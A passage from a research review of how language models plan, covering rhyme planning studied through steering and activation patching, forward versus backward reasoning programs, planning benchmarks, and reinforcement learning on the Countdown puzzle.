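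The two findings are compatible. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chooses the right article unaided, while Maar and colleagues measured whether intervening on the model changes how often it uses each article. An intervention can reveal a tendency too weak to decide the choice. Hanna and Ameisen also found planning features in models that did the task badly. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer of these features were active when the model got "an" wrong than when it got it right.

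Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and also learn what that word requires in each kind of sentence, so training may improve simpler skills first. Following Bachmann and Nagarajan, they add that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" in training never has to continue from that mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might therefore create more pressure to plan, though Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

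### Whether a line prepares for its rhyme

A couplet tests planning over a greater distance. Maar and colleagues collected 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". They tested models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, they calculated a steering vector:

*s* = 1.5 × (average activation for the target rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme).

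They added this vector to the model's activations at one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line. They chose the layer and token where the edit worked best, and generated 50 completions for each of 20 first lines that they had not used to calculate the vector.

Except for the models that were worst at rhyming, steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered models produced the natural one. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

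In the second version, "bathed in a golden" already leads to "light". To measure this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. If the model had chosen the remaining words to lead to an "-ight" rhyme, the new word should have that rhyme more often than chance. This happened with unsteered lines from every model. With steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme with unsteered lines, so steering had changed the earlier words as well as the last one. On this basis, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism".

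Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 985 first lines covering 43 topics and reached a different conclusion. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning.

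To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered versions of the second line, then had the model finish both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either version, although the words written under steering should have made it easier to reach. Without steering, the model finished the steered version with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the wording, but there was little sign that the new wording suited the new rhyme any better.

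Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement. The two tests differ in what can influence the last word. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line is still in the context, and the steering either favours the new rhyme or is absent, which leaves the first line to favour the old one. These influences may hide a small effect from the earlier words of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so even a weak effect could show up.

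Their test is also easier to pass, because it removes only one word. A model would score well even if it wrote most of the line without regard to the rhyme and set up the rhyme only near the end, with "in a golden".

Some evidence suggests that models prepare this late. In the Qwen-3 models, features that mark the approaching end of a line cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59–93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, and these heads mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

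Hanna and Ameisen also found some features for specific upcoming words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they injected such features into 100 simple stories, larger models more often built a whole phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on injection strength. The findings suggest that some models plan a phrase at a time, which is far less than a whole line.

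### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented its planned rhyme at the newline. Ma and Rui tested whether other models do the same, using 14 models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied the activations at a single token from the second run into the first. If the model then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", the activations at that token held information that determined the rhyme.

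For nine of the 14 models, the table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui copied the activations at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
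| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied heavily on the newline. Probes also detected clear information about the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but replacing it made almost no difference.

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline. Copying activations at the last word switches the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as copying them at the newline begins to work. The effect at the newline peaks in layer 33, at 63% (uncertainty range 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which by themselves switched the rhyme in 57% of completions. These results come from only five pairs of first lines.

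The results for the last word are less informative than they look. Copying the activations for "fear" at every layer has the same effect as letting the model read "fear" instead of "fright". A rhyme with "fear" then shows that the model can rhyme, but not that it chose an ending in advance. The same problem affects much of Maar and colleagues' evidence, since steering at the last word usually worked best in lower layers, where the activations still mostly represent the word itself. Their stronger evidence comes from the words the models wrote before the rhyme.

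A model that relies on the last word could still be planning. It could refer back to "fright" whenever its choice of a word depended on how the line should end, without keeping a separate plan at the newline. Ma and Rui used patching to find where the rhyme information comes from, but they didn't measure whether the words leading up to the rhyme prepared for it.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui also found that one of these two models uses the newline. Size alone can't explain this pattern, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 doesn't.

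Jacopin first reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, plan a rhyme at a single token position, as had been found in Claude. In one test on Gemma, injecting a feature for "around" at one token raised the probability of that word to 0.457, while injecting it at any other token left the probability near 0.00000005. But the effective token was the last one in the prompt, directly before the rhyming word, so there were no words in between where the model could prepare for the rhyme. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin corrected the claim and reported that the same injection at the newline has no effect in these models.

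Failed interventions also call for cautious interpretation. Jacopin tried six other methods of changing Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, including steering vectors, and none worked, but Maar and colleagues used simple averages to steer every model they tested.

Newer Claude models also seem to choose a rhyme at the newline. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the newline mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". They edited it, replacing these words with "mouse" and "house" and the carrots with cheese. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with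 the difference.

When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. One of the better lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Only its last two words differ from the original, so it supports the claim that the model had chosen an ending more than the claim that the ending shaped the rest of the line. The descriptions can also contain invented details, so the steering result matters more than their text.

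### Planned words in the J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced a different way to read words that a model represents but has not output. One of the many experiments in the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is about planning.

The method measures how a small change in the activations *h* at one token and layer would alter the model's final activations at that token and later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives a matrix *J* for each layer. The model's usual output step then turns the result into probabilities for words:

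lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and *W* converts final activations into a score for each word. The words at the top of the list are those that the activations tend to make the model say, at once or later on. The J-space consists of the activations that combinations of a few such words can describe.

In the couplet experiment, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the word "fight" appeared in the J-space, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the patterns for "fight" and "light", the ending became "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore influenced the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning".

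This meets Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, but over a distance of one word. Anthropic writes that such a swap changes the whole line, but the paper's example describes a change in only the last two words. The paper presents one couplet and gives no success rate. The researchers made their swaps at every token, so it is unclear whether the model retrieves its plan from the start of the line or forms it again as it generates the line.

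A broader test removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Its sonnets then scored well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But its translations and summaries also got worse, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

The paper has much better evidence of multi-step forward reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

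In a longer example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers, and patching experiments confirmed that the layers mattered in the same order. The model chains forward within a single pass, deriving each result from the numbers it already has. The paper's couplet experiment does not show a comparable sequence of subgoals leading back from a rhyme.

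*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method finds something significant inside models, but warns that analysis done after the fact is easy to overinterpret. This applies particularly to the couplet, where a reader can easily infer a plan for the whole line from a change of two words.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Part of the disagreement over open models is about what counts as planning. Most of the models tested seem to plan if a rhyme only has to affect a few earlier words. If the model must choose a particular word before it starts the line and build the line around it, the evidence comes mainly from selected lines by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tests also differ in whether they measure planning for a rhyme family such as "-ight", which has dozens of possible endings, or for a single word such as "rabbit".

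A better test would use two words that rhyme with the first line. After "grab it", researchers could replace the model's representation of "rabbit" with that of "habit" and let it write the second line. They could then delete the first line, cut one, two, four or more words from the end of the second, and have an unmodified copy of the model finish what was left. Any difference in how often the copy ended on "rabbit" or "habit" must come from the remaining words. If the difference disappeared after two or three cuts, the model had planned only a phrase. If it persisted when most of the line was gone, the choice of ending had shaped the line from early on.

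A second experiment could show whether a model stores its plan or works it out again as it writes. Researchers could block the second line's tokens from attending to "grab it" but not to the newline, and then do the reverse. If the model still prepared for "rabbit" with only the newline available, it would have stored what it needed there. In a related test that Ma and Rui propose for Gemma 3 27B, researchers would intervene on the five attention heads to find out whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the newline or responds to it only when researchers put it there.

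## Asking a language model to reason from the goal or from the facts

In the rhyme studies, researchers had to infer from a model's activations and output how it was planning. In other experiments, researchers choose the direction of reasoning themselves. Some write a program that calls the model for one small step at a time, so the direction is explicit in the code. Others ask for a direction in the prompt, but this controls only the order in which the model writes.

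### Deduction in ordinary language

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, found that language models were fairly good at single inferences but bad at chaining several together. They therefore wrote a program that asks for one inference at a time, in a loop of three steps:

1. The model scores the statements in the problem, given the question, and the program selects the ones with the highest scores.
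2. The model reads only the selected statements, without the question, and writes what follows from them.
3. The program adds this conclusion to the problem.

For example, the model derives "Emily is afraid of mice" from "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". After a fixed number of rounds, the program takes the last conclusion as the answer. This almost tripled the performance of a model with 7 billion parameters on ten reasoning tasks. With the program, that model often beat one 40 times its size that worked without it. The method is a form of forward chaining, although the question influences each selection.

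Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, reversed the direction. Their program starts from a statement to prove or disprove and uses four modules, which all call a language model but give it different examples in the prompt:

1. Fact Check looks for a fact that proves or disproves the goal.
2. If there is none, Rule Selection finds the rules whose conclusion matches the goal.
3. Goal Decomposition turns the conditions of one of these rules into subgoals, and the program runs the whole procedure on each.
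4. Once the program has proved all the subgoals, Sign Agreement checks whether the rule supports the goal or its opposite.

The program tries shorter rules first because they usually have fewer conditions. If it finds no proof within a set depth, it answers "unknown". Kazemi and colleagues illustrate the method with the goal "Eric is nice". A smaller version, with invented facts and rules, shows each step:

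- Facts: Eric is big. Eric is young. Eric is cold.
- Rule 1: Rough, cold people are nice.
- Rule 2: Green people are rough.
- Rule 3: Big, young people are rough.

| Goal | Fact Check | Rule Selection | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric is nice | no fact | Rule 1 | subgoals: rough, cold |
| Eric is rough | no fact | Rules 2 and 3 | tries Rule 2, the shorter; subgoal: green |
| Eric is green | no fact | none | unknown; tries Rule 3; subgoals: big, young |
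| Eric is big | fact | | proved |
| Eric is young | fact | | proved, so Eric is rough |
| Eric is cold | fact | | proved, so Eric is nice |

If Rule 1 had said that rough, cold people are not nice, the same steps would have disproved the goal.

Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with Selection-Inference and ordinary chain of thought, using PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. On ProofWriter problems that needed up to five steps and included unprovable statements, LAMBADA's relative gain in accuracy was 44% over chain of thought and 56% over Selection-Inference. On five-step problems from PrOntoQA, another set of logic puzzles, the gains were 37% and 113%. Selection-Inference called the model 3.8 times as often as LAMBADA on one-step problems and 11.8 times as often on five-step ones. Chain of thought still required much less computation than either.

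Selection-Inference had the same weakness as forward chaining in the six-rule example. Every new conclusion gave it more statements to choose from, and its later steps succeeded less often than its earlier steps. When it missed an existing proof, it had usually derived the same conclusion more than once.

The comparison doesn't isolate direction, because the two programs also differ in how they divide up the work and when they stop. When Kazemi and colleagues simply had PaLM write its chain of thought from the goal back to the facts, its answers were about as accurate as with a forward chain, but its proofs were much worse. LAMBADA's advantage therefore depended on a program that kept track of the subgoals and gave the model only small questions.

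Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, made a closer comparison by replacing the backward reasoning in their own system with a forward chain of thought and leaving its checking step unchanged. With GPT-4, the backward version was about 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate on each of five sets of logic problems. Newer models leave less room for improvement on the easier sets. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved 99.57% of the PrOntoQA problems with an ordinary chain of thought and 99.72% with the backward method, so this kind of puzzle no longer shows much about the value of either direction.

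### Planning back from the goal

Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, tested planning in both directions on three kinds of problem, mainly with GPT-4o:

- finding the shortest path through a graph of 10 or 12 nodes
- turning one list of numbers into another with operations such as shifting, reversing or repeating it
- Blocksworld, a classic test in which a planner restacks blocks one at a time, here with four blocks

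They measured how hard a problem was in each direction with breadth-first search, which explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. They ran it once from the start and once from the goal and counted the search steps. The counts can differ a lot when there is a bottleneck. If the goal is a bedroom at the end of a long hallway, a search from the bedroom has only one way to go at first, while a search from the other side of the house has many routes to explore.

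GPT-4o followed the same pattern. Whether planning forward or backward, it was usually more likely to find the shortest path when breadth-first search needed fewer steps in that direction. A bottleneck near the goal therefore made backward planning easier for the model, as it would for a conventional search program.

Overall, though, GPT-4o was worse at planning backward, where it had to write the path 1, 5, 2, 3 as 3, 2, 5, 1. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because it generates text from left to right and because of biases in its training data. Training on reversed paths had made star graphs easy for other models, but GPT-4o had only a few examples in its prompt to learn from.

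Their remedy was to flip the problem, swapping the start and the goal so that the model plans forward from the original goal. The model then reverses the order of the steps and replaces each with its opposite, so that "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red". The table shows the percentage of problems solved in five of the ten settings, with 200 trials in each. In every case, GPT-4o could propose up to six plans and checked them itself before submitting one. The last column shows the results when each attempt randomly used either the original or the flipped problem.

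| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Original or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way graph, 12 nodes | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| One-way graph, 12 nodes | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 80.0 |
| One-way graph, 10 nodes, more edges | 69.5 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 86.5 |
| Lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

Flipping removed most of the weakness in backward planning. Mixing the two versions beat forward planning alone by 3 to 17.5 points in nine of the ten settings. In the tenth, forward planning already solved 99% of the problems.

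Part of this gain comes from variety, because two descriptions of a problem can produce more varied plans than repeated attempts at one description, even if neither direction is easier. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o kept trying to move a block without unstacking it first, even when Ren and colleagues increased the randomness of its output. It didn't make this mistake on the flipped version.

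When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o which end of a graph had the bottleneck, it chose the direction that needed less search 78.5% of the time on two-way graphs and 60.5% of the time on one-way graphs. Guessing would give about 50%.

### When a problem can't be flipped

Flipping requires every action to have an opposite that leads back to the previous state. On a two-way graph, the opposite is the same edge in the other direction. On a one-way graph, the model first has to rewrite the graph with all its arrows reversed, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in doing so.

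An action that destroys information has no opposite that undoes it. The list operation "cut" avoids this problem because it halves a list only when the two halves are identical, so "repeat" always restores the original. If "cut" could remove any second half, both [0, 1, 3, 7] and [0, 1, 5, 5] would become [0, 1], and a model working on the flipped problem would have to guess the missing numbers. Many physical actions can't be undone either. A cook can turn eggs into an omelette, but no plan can turn the omelette back into eggs.

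Backward chaining still works in such cases, because goal regression requires only the conditions that must hold before an action, not an action that undoes it. To have an omelette, the cook needs eggs and a hot pan, so those become the subgoals. *BAR* (2025) describes a language-model agent that plans this way in the video game Minecraft.

*Edit-As-Act* (2026) applies the same idea to editing 3D models of rooms, but its planner leaves out preconditions that already hold in the original room. This saves work, but an earlier action in the plan could make one of those preconditions false, so a separate check rejects actions that would undo what the plan needs.

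Flipping is also harder when the goal is incomplete. A Blocksworld goal may specify only that the red block should be on the orange one, so the model has to invent positions for the other two blocks before it can treat the goal as a starting position. Ren and colleagues give this as the reason flipping alone did worse than forward planning in Blocksworld.

### Current models on backward problems

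Some of the weakness at backward reasoning has lasted into 2025 and 2026. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models the answer to a question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The models couldn't always do it, but they improved when the prompt told them to reconsider the structure of the problem. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that open models, including some from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, are much worse at finding an item in a list by counting from the end than from the beginning. This tests retrieval, not planning, but a model that can't reliably find items near the end of a list may also struggle to write a plan in reverse.

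*Constructing Reverse Thinking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 171 mathematics problems that the researchers judged more efficient to solve backward. Small open models did badly and often ran out of space before finishing. GPT-5 did better but still failed on some problems, typically because it missed a possible case, ignored a constraint or relied on an unchecked assumption. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the models' tendency to reason forward, but a model can make the same mistakes when reasoning in either direction.

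Their idea of reverse thinking is also broader than backward chaining. Their main example, a proof by contradiction, is mostly forward reasoning, since it assumes the opposite of the goal and derives consequences until two statements conflict.

### Current models on classical planning tests

Models have made much larger gains on classical planning tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains used in a 2023 planning competition. The models could write out their reasoning but had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The conventional planners they were compared with each had 30 minutes and one processor core per task.

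| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Tasks solved with all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4o failed on most of Ren and colleagues' four-block Blocksworld problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks with up to 477 blocks. Older claims that language models can't plan are no longer true, and Ren and colleagues' success rates are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

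Replacing names with random ones tests whether a model relies on familiar words such as "truck" or "unstack". Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised disguised versions of well-known domains, including Sokoban, by their structure. It also did nearly as well as before on four domains that it didn't recognise, so memory of similar tasks can't explain the whole result.

Conventional planners still did better in several domains. On Sokoban, the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of 45 ordinary tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. On Rovers, which involves coordinating exploration vehicles, the planner LAMA solved 34 and Gemini solved 16. The planners also used far less computing power.

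*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. It points out that Blocksworld has the same structure as a star graph, with the table as the start node and each tower as a path. To reach a block, a planner has to work out from a shuffled list of facts which tower contains it and which blocks are on top of it.

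In their main tests, no tower held more than one of the blocks needed for the goal, and the bottom block of the new tower was already on the table. If *T* is the set of goal blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

2 × (sum of depth(*b*) over all *b* in *T*) + 2 × (|*T*| − 1)

steps. Three goal blocks with 2, 0 and 3 blocks on top of them would need 10 steps for clearing and 4 for stacking, or 14 in all.

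Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the conventional planners began to struggle at about 25. But those planners had only 60 seconds, so the comparison is better evidence of Gemini's range than of theirs. Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini's successful plans were optimal, but they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and only 21% optimally. When each tower held two goal blocks, it solved about as many, but only 10% optimally.

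None of these scores shows whether a model reasoned forward or backward, because different procedures can produce valid plans for the same problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often solved Blocksworld by moving every block to the table and then building the goal from scratch. The first half of such a plan hardly depends on the goal. Bohnet and colleagues describe a procedure that picks a goal block and clears only the blocks above it, which is closer to means-ends analysis.

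### Abilities that one prompt can miss

Means-ends analysis can also make a large difference as a prompt. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, tested models on 189 problems about mixing liquids. In a simple one, a vessel must end up with 5 litres of a mixture that is 40% liquid 1, 40% liquid 2 and 20% liquid 3. The model can't try every possible volume, so it has to calculate that it should pour 2, 2 and 1 litres. In 53 harder problems, which Li and Kingsford call nonlinear, the liquids first pass through an intermediate vessel, and the model has to decide what to mix there.

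Li and Kingsford prompt the model to choose actions that reduce the difference from the goal, as the General Problem Solver did, and to treat any missing volume as a subgoal to resolve first. After each action, the model writes out the contents of every vessel. The researchers compared this prompt with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and one that has the model imitate a backtracking search. The table gives the percentage of nonlinear problems solved in a single attempt.

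| Model | Chain of thought | Imitated search | Means-ends analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 21.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 14.5 | 15.1 | 12.6 |

An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails two thirds of these problems. Allowing three tries with that prompt would have corrected only part of the error, since the model then solved 64.2% of the problems. The results also show that no single prompt is best for every model, and that a better prompt doesn't help a model that lacks the necessary skills.

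Working from the goal explains only part of the improvement. Across all 189 problems, Claude solved 77.8% with chain of thought and 94.5% with the full means-ends prompt. It still solved 91.0% when Li and Kingsford removed the instructions about subgoals but kept those about tracking the contents and calculating volumes. They switched off the models' built-in extended reasoning, so the gap between prompts may be smaller in normal use.

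*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found much less benefit from prompting. The study compared six prompting strategies on 50 planning tasks with four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Some strategies raised success by up to 20 points for particular models, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered more than the prompt.

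The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan in advance, but the best result was only 40% when models worked as agents, taking one action at a time. An agent could have requested the task description, made the same complete plan and carried it out, so the lower score doesn't show that the models couldn't plan. Most failed runs ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions didn't hold, often without checking the current state.

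A failed test may mean that a model can't solve a problem, or only that it can't solve it in the direction and format the evaluator chose. A valid plan is more conclusive, because it shows that the model can solve at least that problem. To find missed abilities, an evaluator could present each task in its original form and, where possible, with the start and goal swapped, and try forward, backward and means-ends prompts on both versions. Each combination should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation, since otherwise a higher score may only reflect the extra attempts or computation. If a model fails under all these conditions, it is more likely to lack the ability, though another method might still succeed.

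If a program does part of the search, as in LAMBADA, the score measures the model and the program together. An evaluator may still need that score, because anyone with access to the model could write a similar program.

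## Working backward in models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike a prompt to reason backward from the goal. It usually rewards correct final answers, whichever direction the reasoning takes. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why this training helps some models far more than others. They examined four habits of written reasoning as a possible explanation, including backward chaining.

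### Two models and one puzzle

They compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models (models trained only to predict text) with about 3 billion parameters each. They trained both on Countdown, the number puzzle on which multi-token prediction had brought only a small gain.

The training used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 250 steps. The model wrote four attempts at each puzzle, with up to 1,024 tokens per attempt. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and the correct format earned a bonus of 0.1.

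Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer responses and its accuracy rose. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%.

One of the paper's puzzles, making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, illustrates the four habits. Suppose the solver must use every number exactly once, since otherwise 25 + 3 + 4 would be a solution.

- **Verification** means checking a result against what the puzzle requires. The solver works out that 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43 and notes that 43 is not 32.
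- **Backtracking** means giving up an approach that fails. After starting with 25 + 30 = 55, the solver finds no way to reach 32 with 3 and 4, drops the sum and tries 30 − 25.
- **Subgoal setting** means announcing an intermediate target, such as "first make a small number from 25 and 30".
- **Backward chaining** means starting from 32 and asking which operation could have produced it.

| Number needed | Possible last operation | Still to make | Numbers left |
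|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 × 4 | 8 | 25, 30, 3 |
| 8 | 5 + 3 | 5 | 25, 30 |
| 5 | 30 − 25 | nothing | none |

The answer, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, performs these operations in the opposite order. The backward search can also fail. A solver might try 28 + 4 or 35 − 3 as the last operation, but the remaining numbers can't make 28 or 35. The habits also overlap, because the 8 in the table is a subgoal that the solver found by chaining backward.

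Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count the four habits in the models' output, although such automatic labels are less reliable for backward chaining than for verification. Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Even before training, Qwen used all four more than either Llama or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments, for example that 8 × 35 is too high, and instead tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A habit can therefore become rarer in the text while the model still does the same work in another form.

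### Changing the habits before training

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles in a prescribed style, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. They call this priming. One set of solutions used all four habits, one used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one of the other habits.

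Priming with these sets led to large gains during reinforcement learning, and Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Two control sets, one with an empty chain of thought and the other with placeholder tokens matching the length of the real solutions, tested whether longer output alone could explain the gains. With either control, Llama finished at about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming.

In another test, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama only with solutions that used all four habits but reached wrong answers. It did as well as when primed with correct ones. Llama evidently needed examples of how to search rather than examples of right answers, since reinforcement learning could select for right answers later.

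When the priming set contained all four habits, backtracking and verification grew during reinforcement learning, while backward chaining and subgoal setting faded. But each of the latter two persisted when the set paired it with backtracking alone. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that backtracking and verification were the most critical habits in Countdown.

Every behavioural priming set included backtracking, so no model learned from backward chaining alone. The study is therefore good evidence that these habits help a model learn as a group, but much weaker evidence that backward chaining helps by itself.

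Working backward may also offer little advantage in Countdown, because the puzzles are small. With four numbers, there are 6 pairs to combine first and 6 possible results for each pair, counting both orders of subtraction and division. Continuing this way gives at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations, and three numbers give only 108. A model can therefore get far by making sensible guesses and checking them, without working backward from the target. A puzzle with ten numbers might favour different strategies.

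Priming on Countdown solutions could also have taught Llama something specific to the puzzle. To address this, Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and from a similar collection. They found that habits such as backtracking and verification were rare even there. They made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed these habits and one from documents that showed almost none. A larger Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers.

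Llama continued its pretraining on one of the two sets of text before reinforcement learning on Countdown. It improved about as much as Qwen after training on the habit-rich text, but only a little after training on the control text. The rewriting instructions for the habit-rich set explicitly asked for the habits, so the contrast doesn't come only from the original web pages. But the result shows that text that isn't about Countdown can prepare a model to learn the puzzle.

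### The same habits in other models

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) repeated the Countdown training with the same two models. Qwen rose from near zero to about 58%, again with more verification and backtracking. They then compared priming on dialogues between several characters discussing a problem with priming on ordinary single-voice solutions to the same problems. By step 150, Llama had reached 40% after the dialogues and about 18% after the single-voice solutions. So correct worked examples are not enough by themselves, and their style makes a large difference.

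They also strengthened one feature in the activations of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The feature marks surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", and strengthening it raised the model's Countdown accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Backward chaining increased by about 0.8 instances per solution, but verification increased by 5.8, and the other two habits also increased. The result shows that one internal feature can influence backward chaining, but the gain in accuracy could have come from any of the habits or from none of them.

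Backward chaining is even rarer in harder mathematics. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calls. They used GPT-5.4 to classify each step in the model's solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The table shows five of the eight types as percentages of all steps.

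| Type of step | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Verification | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Backtracking | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Non-productive | 21.4 | 14.2 |

When non-productive steps become rarer and the rest of the mix stays the same, every other share goes up. This alone would have raised backtracking from 5.6% to 6.1%, more than half of its increase. It would have added almost nothing to backward chaining, so the rise in backward chaining needs another explanation. However, Pardinas and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from backward chaining, which makes up one step in a hundred.

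Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, examined mathematics and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve only after reinforcement learning. The habits of verification, backtracking, backward chaining and anticipation contributed very little to these new successes.

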